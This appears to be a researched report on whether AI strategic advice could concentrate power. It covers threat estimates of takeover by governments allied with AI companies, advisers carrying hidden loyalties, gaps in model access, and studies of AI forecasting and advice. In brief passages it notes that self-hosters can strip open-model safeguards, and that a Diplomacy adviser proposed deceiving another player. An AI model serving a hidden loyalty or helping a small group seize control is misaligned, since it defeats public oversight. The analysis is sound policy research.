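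The providers also have to be actually independent. If all three advisers are adapted copies of one company's model, they may share a hidden loyalty, and their agreement provides little assurance. A president who chooses the suppliers could choose three that are loyal to him. Buying from several companies also doesn't stop each of them from keeping its best adviser for its own executives. Using several providers would be a useful precaution, but it would have to be combined with inspections. Forethought wants auditors to examine models, training data and the code used in training, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also calls for robust technical methods of finding hidden agendas.

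### How likely extreme concentration is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Nonplus is the pseudonym of a poster on the forum LessWrong.

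| Who takes control | What nonplus concludes |
|---|---|
| An autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government together with a leading AI company | One of the two largest routes |
| Leaders of AI companies without a head of government | About 8% across all such routes |

Most of the risk, in nonplus's estimate, involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for a smaller share, mainly because their government could notice the danger and step in before they took over. Amodei similarly ranks the Chinese government first and AI companies last. But he lists governments and companies as separate threats, whereas nonplus considers an alliance between them one of the most likely routes to a takeover. Such an alliance would combine a president's control of a state with a chief executive's control of the best AI,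 and neither leader has both alone.

The figures are informed guesses. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The figures cover every means of taking control, so we can't tell how much of the 23% is due to better strategic advice. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the probability of reaching this outcome that way at about 12%. But fewer than 25 people is a very strict threshold. It would exclude a ruling party whose few thousand senior members ran the world, although most people would call that an extreme concentration of power.

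### Governments and competitors as restraints

The figure for companies is low for good reason. However well its AI advises it, a company has offices, staff and datacentres in a country whose government can send in the police. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by one. Cotra would answer that the police may by then depend on the company's AI, or that the company may keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. Both possibilities require the company to have a large lead and the government to miss or tolerate what is happening for long enough.

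Governments do give AI companies a good deal of freedom. In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A government that handles ordinary oversight this way might still act against an attempted takeover, but it would have less information to help it notice one. Davidson, interviewed in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed.

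If the government does take over the company, it prevents a chief executive from having sole use of the best adviser, but the president may then have it instead. The reply therefore works against the group of routes that nonplus estimates is least likely, and does little about the others. Restraints on the government itself, from courts, legislatures, voters and other countries, would help against those.

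A reply that applies more widely is that developers compete, so any one person would find it hard to monopolise several good advisers from different companies. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that the leading companies were very close, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* reports the economist Jason Furman's observation that the leading edge of AI had become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating as many other industries have. Any takeover would also start from a world where power is still fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

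Noahpinion is less sure that the competition will last. By spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the business, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. Cybersecurity could strengthen the two leaders further, because attackers and defenders each need a model at least as good as the other's. Strategic advice might work the same way, since a party that learns its rival has a better adviser will want that adviser too. Both would then pay the same supplier. But the post also says that Google and Chinese developers may catch up if progress slows.

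Both sides can accept that the top developers are close today and still disagree about the future, depending on how fast they expect AI to improve itself. Cotra proposes a rule requiring companies to sell anyone access to the models they use internally, which would help in either case. She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with a third party verifying compliance. Under the first rule, the small party could consult the same model as the company's executives on the same day, though not with the same budget. It would also put the most dangerous capabilities, including hacking, on sale unless regulators made exceptions, and someone would then have to decide who qualified.

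## Whether rivals get the same models

Without a rule like Cotra's, developers decide when their customers get a model, and governments sometimes overrule them. Two rivals can also get unequal help because one relies on open-weight models, has fewer permissions, has less money for computing or faces restrictions because of nationality. Researchers have measured some of these gaps, but nearly always with tests of mathematics, programming or hacking, so their results are only a rough guide to who gets better strategic advice.

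### How long developers keep a model to themselves

Anthropic first planned to release its Mythos model widely in February 2026, but held it back for four months to build protections against misuse. Amodei said this in October, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos in the meantime, and a small group of outside organisations could use it from April.

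A single delay isn't enough to establish a trend, and this one had an unusual cause. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the jump in hacking ability in an early version of Mythos one of the largest it has seen since it began testing models. A model without such a jump might reach the public much sooner.

New laws could make the delays longer. In October 2026 Anthropic told California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. US senators had debated a similar power in September, but Congress left for its pre-election break without acting. Such an order might well protect the public, but if it blocked only the release and not the company's own use, the company's staff could still get advice from the model while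 nobody else could.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A party that runs an open-weight model to avoid depending on a company has to accept one that is less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that, by this score, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, roughly the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

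The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results would put it level with models that were only two months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

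1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities into points. GPT-5.5 gets 1260 and DeepSeek V4 gets 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

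The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement between the four-month and eight-month estimates. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test built by CAISI, they scored 44% and 78%. A model can do well on public problems because its training data included them. Its developer can also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, roughly the ratio between the two estimates. It adds that careless hosting can make an open model look worse than it is, but that probably didn't happen here, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself and reproduced one of the developer's published results.

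The two estimates also describe different things, since Epoch averaged the best open-weight models over several months and CAISI tested one model. Epoch's scores are uncertain too. It gives Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April, 151.6 points, but the range of about 148 to 159 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the later figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mostly fall between four months and eight.

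| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range is wide because the lag depended on task length. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow hacking tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks with many steps. Planning a campaign also takes many steps that depend on one another, so the lag in strategic advice may be closer to the upper end of that range, though nobody has tested this.

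By the end of 2026 the estimates had spread further apart. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall as much as nine months behind. It cited the current index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on an early version of the index, which he keeps fixed so that old and new models face the same tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on his measure Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled a closed model released 64 days earlier, and that most open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. The same model can therefore look close to the best on old tests and far behind on new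 ones. A user trying to surprise a well-advised rival will probably notice the lag, though it may be hard to notice on familiar problems.

The supply of these models isn't secure either. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses throughout the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models. It regards free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that China has begun to make money from it. The committee isn't neutral in the rivalry between the US and China, but Chinese AI companies do have a revenue problem. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If they started charging for their best models and stopped releasing the weights, everyone who depends on open-weight models could quickly fall further behind.

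### Which users get the restricted versions

When Anthropic began to share Mythos in April 2026, it chose the recipients itself. Through Project Glasswing, it gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that run important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. By late June more than 100 companies and institutions had access to its successor, Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI included ordinary customers. Axios reported that they would get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

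OpenAI withheld only a function, so a small party that subscribes to Astra can get strategic advice for its campaign from the same model as a large party. Anthropic withheld the whole model, including whatever skill it had at planning. Glasswing partners received Mythos for defensive security work, but a bank that also asked it how to outmanoeuvre a competitor would have had a better adviser than that competitor for some months.

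No developer appears to have created a restricted tier specifically for strategic advice. Developers' rules depend on the purpose of the advice, and they change from year to year. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, and required the company's approval for national-security and intelligence work. Anthropic's September 2025 policy had narrower political restrictions, permitting policy research and ordinary political discussion but prohibiting deceiving voters and targeting them for campaigns.

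Military planning shows even more clearly that developers have restricted other uses rather than strategic advice. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, American defence and security agencies have reportedly used Claude for operational planning. When Anthropic negotiated with the Department of Defense, it asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but not for planning.

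Rules about purpose may also favour whoever is already in office. A small party that asks which districts to canvass is obviously campaigning, while a minister who asks which districts would benefit most from a rent subsidy is making policy, even if she also wants their votes. Anyone can also disguise the question, for example by asking about sales regions instead of districts.

Open-weight models make such rules even easier to avoid. CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risks but doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So someone who wants advice that the leading developers refuse to give can probably get it from an open model some months behind.

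### What a larger computing budget buys

Developers limit how much subscribers can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, in July 2026 subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for one week, after which they had to pay for it with usage credits.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives some idea of what extra money can buy. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

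Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and several different set-ups, and it solved three more problems. All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so Epoch spent roughly eleven times as much to get two and a half times as many solutions. The cheapest successful attempts at the three extra problems cost only $363, $405 and $617. But Epoch couldn't know in advance which problems Astra would solve, so it also paid for 172 attempts at problems Astra never solved.

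People at an AI developer can combine a large budget with a better model. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, which it had produced with a model it hadn't released. We can't tell how much of OpenAI's lead came from the model and how much from the budget, because AI companies disclose little about how they get such results.

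All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the Lean checker can identify the one attempt in a hundred that succeeded, so a rich user can afford 99 failures. Nobody can check a campaign plan that way, so a party that pays for a hundred plans may not know which one to follow.

Two rivals with the same subscription may still differ in how many simulations they can run. In the election example, the small party might be able to run 10 and the governing party 10,000. The small party wants to know whether *q*, the probability that the governing party replies to a concentrated campaign, is below the threshold of about 0.43. If *q* is really 0.6 and the simulations are realistic, the simulated governing party replies 60% of the time. There is still a 17% chance that the small party will see four or fewer replies in its ten runs and wrongly decide to concentrate. It would then win 1.2 seats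 on average instead of 1.44. Running 10,000 simulations would therefore gain the small party only about 0.04 seats on this question (17% of 0.24), and it could get nearly all of that gain from 100.

The extra runs help little here because they only estimate the same quantity more precisely. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a thousand times as many runs make the estimate about 32 times as precise, which is more precision than the small party needed. More runs also don't correct errors in how the model predicts people's behavior. If the real governing party would reply only 30% of the time but the simulated one replies 60% of the time, 10,000 runs will still put the reply rate near 60%.

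Searching for an unusual plan is different. Suppose one in every thousand plans the model proposes would give either party a decisive advantage. The small party has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan in ten tries, and the governing party is almost certain to find one in 10,000. The governing party still has to recognise the plan. That may be hopeless for a vague idea about public opinion, but a lawyer can check fairly quickly whether a loophole in the election law is real. A thousandfold advantage in computing is therefore most dangerous where good ideas are rare and easy to verify, as legal loopholes often are.

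### Export controls and quarrels with suppliers

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. It believed the government had acted after learning that users could bypass Fable 5's restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026).

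American organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the order had kept Mythos from Australian security agencies, although Australia is a close ally that shares intelligence with the United States. The episode lasted less than three weeks, but a government that had built its planning around either model would have lost that model's advice overnight because of a decision in another country.

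A government can also cut itself off from a company's models. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the dispute over weapons and surveillance, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. By May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

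The quarrel probably didn't leave the Pentagon with much worse models, because the leading developers' models are so close in capability. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's general index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's best public model and 162 for OpenAI's previous one. A large American buyer can switch suppliers, but if Washington applied an order like the one in June to every American developer, foreign buyers would have to fall back on open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

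Even a country with a good model of its own needs the hardware to run it. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, but estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In a long contest, the gap in computing power may matter more than the gap in models. If both governments had identical models, the American one could in principle run many more copies and so search for plans more effectively. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) also lists electricity, cooling water and skilled workers as national limits. It compares a country that relies on foreign AI to an air force that flies from another country's aircraft carriers and can lose the use of them at any time. Its model of this competition is qualitative and assumes that states will manipulate each other's access, so it isn't evidence that they will.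 The June order is better evidence, although it lasted only 18 days.

American policy aims to keep the US ahead of China in AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The US has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through datacentres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

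### Which gaps close with time

Any fixed level of ability becomes widely available fairly quickly. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that continues, a volunteer in the small party will be able to run the equivalent of today's best adviser at home by the end of 2027. That would be enough for any task with a fixed standard, such as working out that three published bills together form a scheme to postpone elections.

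A party that always gets new models six months after its rival will be behind at every election, however much its own planning improves. Whether this matters depends on how long the rival needs to carry out a scheme. If the governing party can devise one with a new model and push it through parliament in three months, the scheme will have passed three months before the opposition gets a model that could have warned it. If the scheme takes two years, the opposition gets the model while there is still time to go to court. Longer notice periods for changes to election law would therefore reduce the value of a short lead, without anyone having to share a model.

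Differences in budget don't shrink over time in the same way. When the price of a simulation falls by 90%, the small party can run 100 instead of 10, and the governing party 100,000 instead of 10,000. This still narrows the gap on questions like the one about *q*, where 100 runs are nearly as good as any larger number. But the governing party keeps most of its advantage in finding rare loopholes until the small party can also afford thousands of runs. National restrictions follow no schedule, since a government can impose or lift them in a day.

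## How good the advice is and who gains most from it

AI strategic advice is worth having only if it is better than what a party's own people would have come up with. This is hard to test because most strategic decisions take years to turn out well or badly, and the outcomes of past decisions may already be in the model's training data. Crowdfunding campaigns avoid both problems because they end within weeks and nobody knows beforehand how much they will raise.

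### A tournament with unknown outcomes

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for new products in advance. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, during the campaigns, and put them in a public archive before the results came in.

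Everyone read the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each product, its team and its risks but left out its name, the money raised so far and backers' comments. The 19 models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude and Grok 4, along with several open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. Its ranking ordered the projects by how many comparisons they won.

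The researchers recruited two groups. The first was 346 employed American managers, who each judged three pairs of projects online. The researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have used a chatbot, then combined the remaining answers into one ranking. They caught some chatbot users by hiding instructions to chatbots in the text. The second group was three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed. Each earned $400, and the one who did best earned another $400.

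The main score is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The last column below gives the money that a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
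|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers ordered the projects barely better than chance, yet their five favourites raised nearly as much as the best possible five, because the amounts were extremely uneven, from $10 to $481,926. Two projects, a control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's money, so the last column mostly reflects whether a forecaster picked those two. A party that has to rank a hundred districts needs accuracy across the whole ranking, which is where Gemini excelled, but a party looking for the one or two districts where it could unseat a minister might have done as well by asking the managers.

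Gemini's lead over the managers in rank correlation is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor might be (p = 0.063). Gemini was also identified as the best of 19 models only after the results were known, whereas someone seeking advice has to choose a model beforehand. That choice is hard, because the two Claude models ranked near the bottom despite strong results on common benchmarks, and Google's smallest Gemma model beat one several times its size. In a second round with 26 new projects, which only the models attempted, GPT-5 at its high-effort setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.63, so the best models' foresight seems to be real even if their order isn't stable.

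Foresight rose with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, but had no clear relation to scores for general knowledge or programming. This result is tentative because it covers only 19 models. If it holds, programming tests are a poor guide to which party has the better adviser, and estimates based on them are a poor guide to how far open-weight models lag. One open-weight model, DeepSeek's reasoning model of late 2025, captured 89% of the top-five money.

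When Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the score fell from 0.74 for Gemini alone to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human check makes a good forecast worse. However, they only combined finished rankings, so an investor who questioned the model's ranking while forming her own might still have improved on it.

Nor did it help much to ask a cheaper model repeatedly. In the second round, ten runs of one DeepSeek model raised its score only from 0.51 to 0.55, and ten runs of a small Llama model lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.30. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between runs is *r*, then *n* runs carry as much information as

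n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.9, ten runs are worth about 1.1. On a question like this, a party with a large budget would therefore do better to pay for a better model than for extra runs.

The study is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its human forecasters were not the best in the world. The more serious limitation for strategic advice is that nobody on Kickstarter was trying to defeat the forecasters. Backers didn't learn of a prediction and change their minds to thwart it, as the governing party would if it noticed the small party's volunteers gathering in three districts. Csaszar and colleagues leave rivals' reactions, among other things, for later research. Their tournament tests forecasting and choosing between given options, but not whether a model can think of good options or anticipate an opponent.

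### Forecasting contests

AI has also improved quickly in forecasting contests on broader subjects than Kickstarter, including politics, wars and prices. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) still had its professionals ahead but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

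On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A small party could afford what Liang spent, which is good evidence for the hopeful view, at least about forecasting. Such a party could also buy individual forecasts from the start-up FutureSearch, which charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes for each, whereas a team of superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week.

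The cup is a weaker test of AI against the best people than the headline suggests, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world and its questions run for four months at most. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Its writer, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI has worse judgement than people but makes up for it with research. Preseen's system, for instance, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and it can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

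ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. In July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. A gap like the one observed would therefore be quite common between equally accurate forecasters, though this doesn't prove that the two are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares a changing set of AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute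 concedes that its estimate gets less reliable with time and plans to collect a new round of human forecasts.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the market's price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard improved on that price. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than if they had copied it, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Even an excellent forecaster may therefore add very little for someone who can see a market price. The small party has no market on its chances in each of ten districts, so it would probably gain more.

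It would also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen *if* the party does one thing instead of another. An example is the probability *q* that the governing party replies if the small party concentrates its volunteers. The contest questions are mostly about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

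Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governing parties replied to 60% of the concentrated campaigns in past elections. Small parties may have concentrated mainly where they were already strong, in districts that governing parties were watching anyway. The chance of a reply to a party that nobody is watching could then be 20%, in which case it should concentrate. The adviser has to work out what the party's choice would cause, and past frequencies alone aren't enough for that.

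A model can also forecast better than its user without improving the user's own forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues cite a study by Schoenegger and others in which AI assistants did improve people's forecasts, but also an experiment by Kanis and others in which using a language model considerably changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. In another experiment they cite, by Camuffo and others, the tool's design affected whether people examined its suggestions or passively accepted them, and how confident they became. The small party's campaign manager could therefore feel, after a long session with a model, that she understands the election much better, even though her prediction of who will win is no more accurate.

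### Replacing skill or rewarding it

Suppose an experienced campaign team finds a good plan for 50% of its problems and a team of amateurs finds one for 20%. An AI adviser then gives both teams a single plan for each problem, and 60% of its plans are good. If both teams follow the advice, both have a good plan 60% of the time, and the 30-point gap disappears because the advice replaces the skill the amateurs lacked.

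A second adviser gives both teams a list of five plans, only one of which is good. The experienced team recognises it 80% of the time, while the amateurs choose at random and succeed 20% of the time, as before. Both teams read the same list, but the gap between them doubles to 60 points because the benefit depends on skill at choosing. The amateurs could even end up worse off by taking the advice, if the four bad plans are worse than the mediocre ones they used to follow.

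Something like the second case seems to have happened in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small-business owners, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. Half got free, unlimited use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It had instructions about Kenyan business and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers then surveyed both groups about their revenue and profits four times over about two months, and combined the results into an index measured in standard deviations.

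| Business owners | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Compared with similar owners who had the guide, the weaker half of owners with the adviser had nearly 10% lower revenue or profits, and the stronger half had about 15% higher. The evidence is fairly strong that the adviser harmed the weaker half (p = 0.007) and that it affected the two halves differently (p = 0.013). The stronger half's gain is less certain because its confidence interval includes zero.

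In their 2024 draft, the researchers first thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The version that a management journal later accepted, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners carried out, since both groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice. Their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to lower their prices or advertise more, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners found suggestions that suited their business, such as selling cold sodas to customers waiting at a car wash or renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe.

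The researchers conclude that the adviser amplified differences in judgement. That fits the examples, but the stronger owners also had more money coming in. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, but can cut prices without spending anything first. If weaker owners chose the generic suggestions because they couldn't afford the others, better judgement wouldn't have helped them much. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but giving some of the weaker owners a small grant along with the adviser would be one way to find out.

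The trial also used a model that is now out of date. It ran from May to November 2023, when 80% of the owners had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a newer model. The Kickstarter tournament gives some reason to expect a different result today, because by late 2025 the best models were better than most of the people in it at choosing between other people's business ideas. A current model might pick the one good suggestion from its own list and so turn the second kind of adviser into the first. But it would need to know that customers at this car wash wait for half an hour in the sun. The owner knows that and may not think to mention it, so she would still need some skill to use the adviser well.

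AI advice did narrow the gap between novices and veterans in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break their promises to help each other. In 2022 Meta built CICERO, an AI that plays the game at a superhuman level. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned it into an adviser for human players in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). They ran twelve games with 41 people, including veterans and newcomers who didn't know the rules. On each turn the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

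Novices who received both kinds of advice gained points at about the same rate as veterans. In the five games where novices received both, only one player was eliminated before the end, compared with the usual three or four. Players without any advice did slightly worse than the rest, but suggested messages alone were associated with worse results than no advice.

Advice may replace skill only where the adviser is more skilled than the user, which would explain the difference between moves and messages. CICERO's choice of moves is close to the best possible, and the adviser gave a novice a complete set of moves that she could simply enter. But earlier research by some of the same people found that humans still communicated better than CICERO. Some of the suggested messages also didn't fit a player's goals. When Russia complained about a surprise attack on Warsaw, the adviser proposed feigning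 ignorance. The player ignored this, asked Turkey for support and kept the city.

Novices accepted 33% of the suggested moves and veterans only 6%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because veterans were reluctant to take good advice. If they had accepted it as often as the novices did, they might have stayed ahead, or they might not have, because near-perfect moves leave little for experience to add. Forty-one players are too few to settle this. The adviser is also an older, specialised system that needs an expensive graphics processor. The result shows that strategic advice can lift complete beginners to a respectable level in a contest with clear rules. Politics has fewer clear rules, and a campaign adviser as reliable as CICERO at choosing moves may not exist yet.

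### When the other side has help too

In Kenya, few of the owners probably competed with one another, so the trial measured what happens when one business gets an adviser and most of its rivals don't. If every car wash on a street got the same advice, they would all sell cold sodas and earn something from them, but none would attract customers from the others. Another owner in the trial found alternative power sources to keep working during blackouts, which would be worth nearly as much to him if all his rivals did the same. So the stronger owners might keep part of their 15% gain if everyone were equally well advised, but the trial doesn't show how much.

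All players in the Diplomacy games had access to the same adviser, but the software decided at random who would get advice on each turn, so an advised player often faced unadvised ones. CICERO also played for itself and won eight of the twelve games. It would have won several of them by chance, since it apparently controlled every power without a human player, which was two to five of the seven in each game. Even so, a system acting for itself may beat people who only take its advice, which would favour actors able to hand decisions over to the model entirely.

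Professional Go players are the closest example of a group of rivals with equal help from AI. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players, and from 2017 players could study with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used one such program, KataGo, to judge the quality of professionals' moves from 1950 to 2021. Quality changed comparatively little until 2016, then rose substantially. Players can't consult a program during a serious game, so they must have learned to choose better moves themselves.

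But each game of Go has one winner and one loser, so if every professional improves by the same amount, each wins as often as before. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), measured how far about half a million moves by winners, and as many by losers, fell short of an AI's standard. The average shortfall was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference per move is small, but it adds up over a game. A player who had trained with such a program a year before everybody else might have won far more often until the others caught up.

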